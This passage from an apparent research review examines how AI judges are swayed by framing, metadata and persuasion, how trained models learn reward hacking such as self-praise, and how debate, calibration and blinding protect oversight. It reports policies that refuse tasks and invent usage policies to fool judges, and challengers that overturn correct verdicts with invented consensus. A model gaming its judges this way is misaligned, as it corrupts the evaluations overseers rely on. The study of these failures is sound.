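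The two labels also work differently, since "CHF" directs attention toward a cause, while "in force" suggests that there is nothing to find. A closer medical equivalent of "in force" would be a chart entry reading "embolism excluded", based on a test that misses half of all clots. Presenting the line as an unverified note is like writing "patient thinks it's heart failure" on the chart, because the next physician can then see how little evidence supports the label.

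When a judge passes work without comment, it can also start diagnostic momentum. If a pipeline saves that verdict beside the record, the next reader can't tell whether the judge compared the texts or only repeated the record.

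## Training and oversight experiments with judges that can be swayed

A judge that wrongly passes an answer in a benchmark distorts one score. If developers train a model on that judge's verdicts, the mistake can also change how the model writes.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In the classic method, a judge reads two answers to the same prompt, a and b, and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model, r, which gives each answer a number. They choose the numbers so that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the judge's choices as well as possible:

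P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every reward would not change them.

The model being trained, called the policy, then writes new answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this step as maximizing the learned reward while limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point.

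Many newer systems skip the reward model. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets becomes its reward. A popular algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so here too only the differences between scores matter.

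### Which frames a model can learn to use

We can treat a judge's score as the sum of an answer's quality, a bonus for any framing in its text, and the effect of any metadata shown with it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation, with a true reward, a bias that depends on the text, and random noise.

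If two answers are equally good but one adds "This answer is complete and correct," and the judge gives that sentence one point, the answer containing it wins 73% of the time. The reward model also receives the sentence as input, so it can reproduce the judge's choices by giving the sentence one point. The policy can then increase its reward on every prompt by adding the sentence, even if doing so displaces content worth half a point. The sentence can spread from 2% of answers to nearly all of them, raising the average reward by almost one point without improving quality.

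Metadata works differently because the policy doesn't write it and the reward model normally doesn't read it. Suppose a line naming a famous author adds two points to the judge's score for an answer. If both answers have the line, the points cancel. If the pipeline attaches it to one answer at random, it acts as noise. An answer that is one point better will lead by three points half the time and trail by one point the other half, so it wins about 61% of comparisons instead of 73%. The reward model will put the better answer ahead by about 0.45 points instead of 1. It still ranks the answers correctly, but developers need more comparisons to learn the ranking.

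The exception is metadata that correlates with a feature of the text. Suppose the famous author likes bullet points, so the line appears beside 90% of the answers with bullet points and 10% of the others. Answers with bullet points then get an average of 1.8 extra points, and the others get 0.2. A reward model that reads only the answers will attribute most of that difference to the bullet points, and the policy will learn to write them. Earlier scores are a likely source of such correlations because they depend on the text. If a first judge rewards self-praise and a second judge anchors on the first one's score, self-praise will raise the second score too, even if the second judge would otherwise have ignored it.

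A favorable line on every answer can also do harm. Once it has raised most answers to the top mark, the judge can no longer tell good answers from bad, and the policy has nothing to learn from.

A frame can also come from the user's message. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that AI assistants gave more favorable feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. It also found that people, and reward models trained on people's choices, sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. A policy trained on such choices can learn to agree with whatever opinion the message reveals.

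To find out whether a policy has learned a frame, researchers track its scores from the training judge and from an independent check during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that a judge with a fixed bias shifts its scores by a constant, so the bias can't make one curve rise while the other falls. This is correct for a bias that adds the same amount to every answer, but a fixed preference for self-praise can still make the curves diverge, because the share of answers containing self-praise changes as the policy learns.

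### Training with a known bias in the reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately built such a bias into the reward. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against the rubric, and a second judge checks only for a chosen feature, such as explicit self-praise. If the feature is present, the answer gets an extra 0.5, which is a large bonus because the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on health questions from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct.

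With the self-praise bonus, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score fell or stalled. The table shows how the trained models did on separate tests.

| Training | HealthBench, after training on health questions | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric reward only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Rubric reward and a bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
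| Rubric reward and a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Both models trained with the self-praise bonus ended up worse than the untrained model. Because the runs differed only in the bonus, this is good evidence that framing in the text can spoil training. However, the researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the table doesn't show how much harm an ordinary judge's bias toward self-praise would do.

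The damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers. The model trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without the bonus. The judge may have favored the habits that the bonus encouraged.

A policy does not always learn a frame that it could learn, because reinforcement only works on answers the policy happens to write. In two of the eight combinations of task and bonus, the policy never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it hardly ever produced the rewarded feature. In the other six, exploitation began between step 68, for a bonus on phrases of blessing, and step 478, for self-praise. It tended to begin sooner for features that were more common in good answers early in training. Self-praise started late because it was less common in good answers than in bad ones. Six runs are too few to establish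 a general rule, but the order stayed the same when the researchers varied the size of the bonus.

### Self-praise that nobody planned

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-praise emerged with an ordinary judge. A larger model received science questions and their rubrics and wrote answers meant to score as highly as possible. A small model learned to imitate those answers and then went through rubric-based training, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

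By step 600, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the small model's answers for mentioning the rubric or asserting their own quality. In one answer to a physics question, the model wrote that a derivation had been presented, that the text was at least 7,000 words long and that it "meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this answer full marks. A rival model's answer to the same question contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

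The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score for all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. This drop comes close to measuring how much the claims had raised scores, but the new instructions were also stricter in other ways. Requiring a quotation could lower the score of a vague answer that makes no such claims. Deleting the claims and regrading with the original prompt would give a cleaner estimate.

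The size of the drop may also depend on the judge and on when training stops. On held-out questions, GPT-4o-mini used similar rules to score two models trained by this method and gave them 0.682 and 0.815.

The rival model learned to match the larger model's probabilities for the next word at each point in its own answers, instead of imitating finished answers. After the same rubric-based training, only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and regrading barely changed its score (0.894 to 0.889). The likely reason, as CHERRL suggests, is that the imitator had picked up some self-praise before the judge began rewarding it, while the rival rarely wrote any. The larger model had been instructed not to mention the rubric, but this evidently didn't prevent the self-praise.

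A stronger judge doesn't always prevent policies from learning to sway their judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as an independent check on policies trained with smaller judges. When the smaller judges answered without reasoning first, the scores they gave rose while the large model's scores fell. When they reasoned first, both sets of scores rose. Qualitative inspection showed that this was because the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. With this strategy, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons on a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The invented usage policy is a frame in the text, and it swayed judges that had taken no part in the training.

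### Scores that rise for other reasons

An answer can also become more convincing without any added claim about itself. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and checked its final answers against a key that the judge never saw. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

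Two comparisons support the view that the judge caused the rise. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed flat. When the judge had to solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and passed only answers that matched its own, it passed none of roughly 380 wrong ones. It could solve 93% of the problems on its own, so seeing the policy's answer had apparently anchored it.

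But Zhou found no frame that could be removed. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. The effect also depends on how many errors the policy makes. When the model could reason freely and initially got 84% of the problems right, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 percentage points. In a repeat with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed the inflation.

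In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

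Most of these errors look like careless reading. The judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or were merely on the right topic, or it inferred statements that the answers never made. A policy could exploit all three errors without framing its work.

The other cause is the rubric itself, since a judge can apply it correctly and still reward worse answers. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, so longer answers with more claims did well. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

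No study here isolates how much framing contributes to a rising score under an ordinary judge. CHERRL isolates a frame, but its judge's preference for that frame is artificial. The others use ordinary judges but don't separate framing from stricter regrading, careless marking or gaps in the rubric. None of them tests the prediction about metadata either. Testing it would require training two policies with the same judge, showing the judge something like a random prior score for only one of them, and then comparing the quality of the policies' answers.

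### One advocate or two

Self-praise is one-sided advocacy, which some oversight methods use by design. In "consultancy", a stronger model argues for an answer to a weaker judge. The judge may ask questions but hears only one framing of the evidence. In "debate", a second strong model argues the other side.

The best-known early comparisons are in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) and *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024). According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate produced clear gains in these studies when the debaters could quote a source text that the judge could not see, and weak or no gains when the judge could see everything.

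The comparison between debate and consultancy depends heavily on how the consultant gets its position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges in these experiments did worse under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. If a judge always believes this consultant, the judge is right 50% of the time, however capable the consultant is. If the consultant can choose its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the same judge is also right 80% of the time. This second setup, called open consultancy, is a fairer comparison with debate and closer to how people use AI, but the judge still accepts every wrong answer, a false pass rate of 100%.

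*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A consultant's greater skill at arguing doesn't help the judge if the consultant may be arguing for the wrong side.

#### A critic who may agree or disagree

Elasky and colleagues compared open consultancy with a debate in which a second model, the critic, may agree or disagree with the proposed answer. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every answer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

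| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate, points | Right verdicts with a check: consultancy | Right verdicts with a check: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
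| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, debate reduced the false pass rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of wrongly failed answers about the same. The lower false pass rate matters for training because passing a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat the mistake.

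Debate didn't help the last two pairs. Their critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once a critic had spoken, the judges checked less and treated the critic's opinion as something to summarize. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking matters more.

The critic supplies both an opposing frame and evidence, such as an input on which the program fails, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The amount of argument alone doesn't explain the gain, because adding a second consultant that argued for an answer of its own did not close the gap with debate on the code tasks. Long exchanges also seem unnecessary, since the critic's opening statement produced the whole improvement.

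In the three successful pairs, the judges' scores came within three points of the critics' own, which would also happen if the judges simply copied the critics. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check the critics' claims. Still, using the critic as the judge might be cheaper and just as accurate, so anyone who uses debate has good reason to test that too.

#### Human judges and weaker models

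Debate has also helped human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain from debate on little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. The COVID-19 study is the better comparison because its groups started almost level, whereas here the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. In both studies the consultants had to defend assigned positions, and in at least the newer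 study half of those positions were false. This makes consultancy look worse than it would if consultants could choose their positions.

In the newer study's tests with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance could explain. Very weak judges may need a less adversarial format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average and slightly worsened that of the two stronger judges.

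Most of these experiments measure a judge's accuracy on fixed tasks, but more accurate judgments don't guarantee a better model after training. Carro and colleagues mention two recent attempts to train with debate. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Having an opponent makes it riskier for a debater to mislead the judge, but both debaters still benefit from any weakness in the judge that neither has a reason to expose.

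### When someone contests the verdict

A judge can also face an advocate after it has decided, for example when a user appeals an automated moderation decision. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a response was safe or a text was AI-generated. After each first verdict, a challenger argued for the opposite verdict for up to ten turns. Five of the six challenges followed a script, and in the sixth another model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

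The table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from the initial verdict after one turn and after ten turns. On the five-point scale, only a move of at least two points counted as a difference.

| Challenge | Yes-or-no: turn 1 | Yes-or-no: turn 10 | Five-point: turn 1 | Five-point: turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
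| Appeal to an expert | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Invented consensus of reviewers | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| All four in rotation | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

The study's headline figure for the adaptive persuader is higher, at 62% to 91% depending on the task. Three models played the persuader, so that figure may count a verdict as changed if any one of them succeeded.

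By comparison, repeating the question or making a trivial change to the prompt altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Mild doubt gives the judge no new information, so a judge that reverses its verdict because of it is yielding to pressure. The invented consensus is harder to assess, because real disagreement from three independent reviewers would deserve weight, and the judge had no way to detect that these reviewers didn't exist.

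#### Corrections and corruptions

A changed verdict can be an improvement. For the five of six datasets that had reference labels, the researchers counted a change toward the label as a correction and a change away from it as a corruption. Corruptions made up 56% to 63% of the changes under the scripted challenges and 70% with the adaptive persuader. At the 70% rate, if 54 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts change, about 38 right verdicts become wrong and 16 wrong ones become right, for a net loss of 22 right verdicts.

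The challenges made the judges less accurate, but these percentages don't show that right verdicts were easier to overturn than wrong ones. If 60% of a judge's first verdicts are right and it reverses right and wrong ones at the same rate, 60% of the changes will be from right to wrong. That could explain the results of the scripted challenges. It explains the adaptive persuader's results less well, because the first verdicts were the same but a higher share of the changes were from right to wrong. A persuader that can tailor its case may be especially good at getting a judge to abandon a right verdict.

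The challengers in this experiment contested every verdict, but a developer who wants a model to pass would contest only the failures. Each successful appeal would then raise measured alignment, even if the judge's original verdict was correct.

The rates would probably be lower on everyday material, since the researchers selected borderline cases. On an unselected sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by the scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, while the adaptive persuader changed about the same share as before. The study had no human judges for comparison, so we don't know whether people would have held out longer.

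The best warning sign that a judge would later change its verdict was disagreement among the nine judges before anyone challenged them, and the risk rose as the split became more even. Letting judges discuss their disagreement does not reliably solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues had copies of the same model deliberate, a judge who was alone or outnumbered with the right answer gave it up more often than an outnumbered judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one. With different models, the pattern reversed.

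## Calculating how much framing inflates measured alignment

How much a frame inflates a safety score depends on how it changes the way the judge grades good and bad outputs, and on how many of each there are.

### The formula and an example

Let q be the true share of a model's outputs that are good, s the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and f the false pass rate. Measured alignment, m, is then

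m = q × s + (1 − q) × f

A frame leaves the outputs alone, so q stays the same. If the frame changes the two pass rates by Δs and Δf, the inflation is

Δm = q × Δs + (1 − q) × Δf

When most outputs are good, a small change in s can affect the score more than a large change in f. If 95% of outputs are good, a one-point rise in s adds as much to the score as a 19-point rise in f. A reader therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the judge wrongly failed fewer good outputs (higher s) or wrongly passed more bad ones (higher f).

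Gupta and colleagues report rates that can be used in an example. On HarmBench, their DeepSeek-R1 judge became more lenient when a note said that high scores would lead to deployment. Suppose this judge grades one model whose outputs are 80% safe and 20% borderline-harmful, and another whose outputs are half safe and half borderline-harmful.

| | Neutral prompt | Deployment note |
|---|---|---|
| Safe outputs passed (s) | 90.6% | 91.9% |
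| Borderline-harmful outputs passed (f) | 66.9% | 76.7% |
| Measured alignment, model with 80% safe outputs | 85.9% | 88.9% |
| Measured alignment, model with 50% safe outputs | 78.8% | 84.3% |
| Gap between the models | 7.1 points | 4.6 points |

The better model gains 3.0 points, about two from harmful outputs and one from safe ones. Its score was already 5.9 points too high under the neutral prompt because the judge passes two-thirds of borderline-harmful outputs, and the inflation adds to that ordinary judge error. The share of outputs reported as unsafe falls from 14.1% to 11.1%, a drop of about a fifth.

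The worse model gains more, about 5.6 points, because it produces more of the outputs that the note affects most. Giving every model the same frame therefore doesn't make a comparison fair. The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by s − f, and the note reduces s − f from 23.7 points to 15.2. A true gap of 30 points is measured as 7.1 points under the neutral prompt and 4.6 with the note. If the note accompanied only the worse model's outputs, the measured gap would be 1.6 points.

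These rates are rough because each comes from about 150 responses, and the change in s amounts to about two of them. Gupta and colleagues classified the responses by how they had produced them. They prompted a model to write responses that were harmful in a deliberately ambiguous way, so some of the "false" passes may be defensible. The result also depends on the type of harm. For overtly harmful responses, the same judge's pass rate barely changed, from 26.5% to 26.0%. If the better model's harmful outputs were all of this type, its score would rise by only 0.9 points.

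### Correcting for the judge's errors

If we know s and f, we can solve the first formula for the true share of good outputs:

q = (m − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. People label a calibration set of outputs as good or bad, the judge grades the same outputs, and comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of s and f. With the neutral rates from the example, the correction gives (85.9 − 66.9) / (90.6 − 66.9), or 80%, the correct value.

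If the judge saw the deployment note during the test but not during calibration, the corrected score would be (88.9 − 66.9) / (90.6 − 66.9), or about 93%. That is 13 points too high, whereas the uncorrected score was only 9 points too high. The model with half its outputs harmful would appear 73% safe. Dividing by s − f, here 0.237, makes any inflation that the calibration missed about four times larger.

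Lee and colleagues assume that the judge passes good outputs at the same rate in calibration as in the test, and likewise for bad outputs. They consider this realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompting strategy in both settings. The assumption fails when a prior score or a note about consequences appears only in the live pipeline, even though the judge and the rubric are the same.

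The correction still works if the share of good outputs in the calibration set differs from the share in the set being evaluated. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in an experiment in which its own method was off by up to 14 points. But the bad outputs in both sets must be similar in kind. If the calibration set contained only overtly harmful responses, the false pass rate would appear to be 26.5%, and the correction would again give 93%, even without a frame.

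Estimating s and f again with the note in place solves the problem on average, since (88.9 − 76.7) / (91.9 − 76.7) is 80%. The remaining difficulty is precision. For n test outputs and a calibration set with n₁ good and n₀ bad outputs, Lee and colleagues give the standard error of the corrected estimate as approximately

√[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − q)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + q² s(1 − s)/n₁ ] / (s − f)

The table applies this to the model with 80% safe outputs, assuming 1,000 test outputs and 300 calibration outputs, half of them good.

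| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, neutral prompt | 85.9% | ±2 points |
| Corrected, neutral prompt | 80% | ±19 points |
| Corrected, with the note in both test and calibration | 80% | ±28 points |
| Corrected, with a better judge (s = 95%, f = 10%) | 80% | ±5 points |
| No judge, people label 300 of the test outputs | 80% | ±5 points |

The raw score has a narrow interval that excludes the true value. The corrected score is right on average, but with this judge it is so imprecise that it is almost useless, and the note makes it even less precise. Anyone with the budget for 300 human labels would do better to have people label the test outputs directly.

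Even with a stronger judge, the corrected result can be no more precise than the same number of human labels alone. The formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that a judge equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be at least 85% accurate for the corrected result to be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, met their condition for this, though Claude Opus 4.6 was closer than weaker judges. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

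### Using the judge to refine human labels

Prediction-powered inference is less sensitive to a changed frame. People label a sample of the tested model's outputs, and the judge only adjusts the result:

q ≈ share that people pass in the sample + λ × (share the judge passes in the test − share the judge passes in the sample)

In the basic version, λ is 1. If the judge saw the deployment note in the test but not in the labeled sample, the estimate would be 80 + (88.9 − 85.9), or 83%. The note's three-point inflation would carry over to the estimate without being amplified. PPI++, a refined version, uses a smaller λ when the judge is weak. In this example λ would be about 0.3, so the estimate would be about one point too high.

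This method requires people to label outputs from every model tested, whereas the same s and f can in principle be used for many models. Lee and colleagues point out that the basic version is also biased when the share of good outputs differs between the sample and the test.

Reusing s and f for several models is risky even without a frame, because a judge may find one model's mistakes harder to spot than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same s and f widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

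The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen, with an s − f of 0.09 compared with 0.38. PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also excluded the true difference. No method worked well with a judge this poor. Fiedler chose biology partly because the judges did badly there, so the size of the error isn't typical. But a frame that appears in only one model's outputs, such as praise for its own answers, would also make s and f differ between the models.

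### Reporting judge-based results

Fiedler recommends reporting whether the scores were corrected, how the judge was calibrated, and what each confidence interval covers. He also recommends giving s, f and s − f with intervals, separately for each model in a comparison, and making weaker claims when these figures are poor. This would expose a poor judge, but it would reveal the effect of a frame only if calibration and testing used the same full prompt.

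NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar official advice. NAAIMES is an international network for AI measurement whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. The document recommends comparing the judge with human judgments on a representative sample, checking it for bias, and reporting results with intervals. It also recommends keeping the judge's logs and prompt templates, which would let someone find a stray score or label later. However, it mainly covers capability tests, and it excludes safeguard tests and tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, which are the most relevant to measured alignment.

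Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for framing, because they measure only the uncertainty from having a limited number of outputs. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) argues that they leave out variation from the prompt's wording, the temperature and the choice of judge, and that this problem gets worse with more data. With 10,000 outputs, the inflated score of 88.9% would have an interval of only ±0.6 points, which would make people more confident in the wrong number.

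Many researchers don't report even a basic check of the judge. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract information from 3,334 papers on text generation at four major conferences. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used AI judges, but only 16% compared a judge's results with human evaluation, about a third of those that used one. Such comparisons often report a correlation, which doesn't change if a frame raises every score equally.

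### When a new version of the judge arrives

Replacing the judge also changes s and f. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals with identical prompts. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was slightly stricter on average, though this could be chance. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

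Zhang and Yang could not reliably convert the old scores into new ones with a simple formula. They fitted a straight line to 24 proposals for Qwen and Gemma, and it failed to predict the average change on the others. Larger samples fixed this for Qwen, but not reliably for Gemma. For both models, even a line fitted to all 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed. The new Gemma model was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment for strictness could work.

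Some of the changes in individual scores were random. Replacing the judge changed 59% of the proposals in Mistral's top 30%, but that was only 14 percentage points more than when the same version scored the proposals twice. The difference was 12 points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. Three pairs of models are too few to show how common large shifts are, and the study measured scores for research proposals, not safety verdicts.

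Applying the correction formula with the old judge's s and f gives wrong results even when the new judge is better. Suppose an evaluator replaces the judge in the example with one that passes 95% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. The model with 80% safe outputs then gets a raw score of 78%, which is nearly right. But if the evaluator keeps using the old s and f, the corrected score is (78 − 66.9) / 23.7, or 47%.

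Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge replaces an old one. Both judges score the same fixed set of examples. The evaluator rejects the new judge if it fails to separate good work from bad, rescores the old work if the ranking of the examples has changed, and recalibrates if only the overall level of the scores has shifted. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds partly after seeing their own data. The audit gave plausible diagnoses for two further pairs of models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but nobody has tested it on a replacement in a working system.

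### Errors that survive several reviews

A pipeline may review the same item several times, so a frame's effect on each review could build up. In the compliance experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an earlier classifier's errors when it couldn't see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it could. If every review corrects the same share, c, of the remaining errors, the share left after k reviews is (1 − c)^k. The last row of the table instead assumes that 30% of the errors are easy, with a 72% chance of correction in each review, and that GPT-4.1 never corrects the rest. This also gives 21.6% in the first review.

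| Assumption | Errors left after 1 review | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label shown, all errors equally hard | 78% | 61% | 48% |
| Label shown, all errors equally hard | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| No label shown, only 30% of errors correctable | 78% | 72% | 71% |

With equal and independent reviews, 70% of the errors remain after three rounds if reviewers see the label, compared with 48% if they don't. But errors are unlikely to be equally hard to catch. In the last row, reviewers who never see the label do no better after three rounds than the second row predicts for reviewers who see it.

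It is just as doubtful that repeated reviews would be independent. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0, where the same prompt nearly always produces the same answer, so having it review an item again would correct almost nothing. A different model would help only if it made different mistakes, and GPT-4.1 repeated about two-thirds of the classifier's errors even without seeing its labels. When later reviewers do see the label, diagnostic momentum could make the errors harder to correct with each round.

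The calculation also leaves out errors that the reviews introduce. Without the label, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's errors but got 52 items wrong that the classifier had right. The formula assumes that the pipeline keeps every correction and sends only the wrong items back for review, but a pipeline can't do this without knowing which items are wrong. If each blind verdict replaces the previous one, only the last review counts, and three reviews are no more accurate than one.

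### Why there is no single inflation figure

Frames can lower scores as well as raise them. The deployment note in the example above raised measured alignment by 3.0 points, but in the other experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a note with a low earlier score cut Claude-4.5-Sonnet's acceptance rate by 22.3 points, so an average of the two effects would not accurately describe either one.

The same deployment note can shift the same judge's verdicts in opposite directions on different material. On WildGuard, the note made DeepSeek-R1 slightly stricter. It passed 96.3% of safe responses, down from 98.6%, and 62.8% of borderline-harmful ones, down from 65.1%. With the note, a model with 80% safe outputs would score 2.3 points lower on WildGuard but 3.0 points higher on HarmBench. Some of the difference may be chance, especially since about a tenth of the WildGuard verdicts with the note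 are missing.

An estimate for a published benchmark would also require the judge's complete input, which benchmark reports rarely include. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep this input, but keeping it does not make it public. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, says that consistent practices for transparent evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

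Without the full prompt, the same score can have different explanations. With the judge in the example, 88.9% could come from a model with 93% safe outputs and a neutral prompt, or from a model with 80% safe outputs and the deployment note. Whoever ran the test can find out which with a paired test, scoring the same outputs with and without the note. In the second case, removing the note lowers the score from 88.9% to 85.9%. This 3-point drop is the inflation, and measuring it takes no human labels. The evaluator can then apply the correction to the 85.9%, using the s and f from the neutral prompt.

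## Tests of blinding and other remedies for AI judges

If a paired test shows that a frame changes a judge's verdicts, an evaluator can delete the frame, move the work to a new conversation, tell the judge to ignore the frame, or combine verdicts given under different frames. Researchers have tried most of these remedies on AI judges, but the evidence for some still comes mainly from studies of people or of models answering questions instead of grading.

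| Remedy | Extra cost | Evidence from AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Delete names, scores and other metadata | Almost none | Works for the deleted cue |
| Reword the work to hide its author | A rewriting call per answer | Small changes helped, a full paraphrase backfired |
| Grade in a new conversation | One more session | Clear gain for a model's own patches, no clear gain for planted errors |
| Warn the judge | About 6% more text | Helped on one task, not on another |
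| Require notes before a verdict | Longer output, often more calls | Large effect, but on pairs of nearly equal quality |
| Ask the question in two opposite forms | Twice the calls | Only the rate of contradictions |
| Average several judges | One call per judge | Cancels only the biases that judges don't share |
| Record a score, then show the context | One more call | No test of accuracy |

### Deleting names, scores and other metadata

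A deleted line can't influence the judge, because the judge receives the same prompt as if the line had never existed. In the experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the prompt without a note is the one a pipeline would send after deleting the note. Whether deletion makes the grades more accurate still has to be tested. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) tested this for code review. Misleading descriptions of proposed code changes caused AI reviewers to miss known security flaws, and removing this metadata allowed the reviewers to find all the relevant flaws they had missed.

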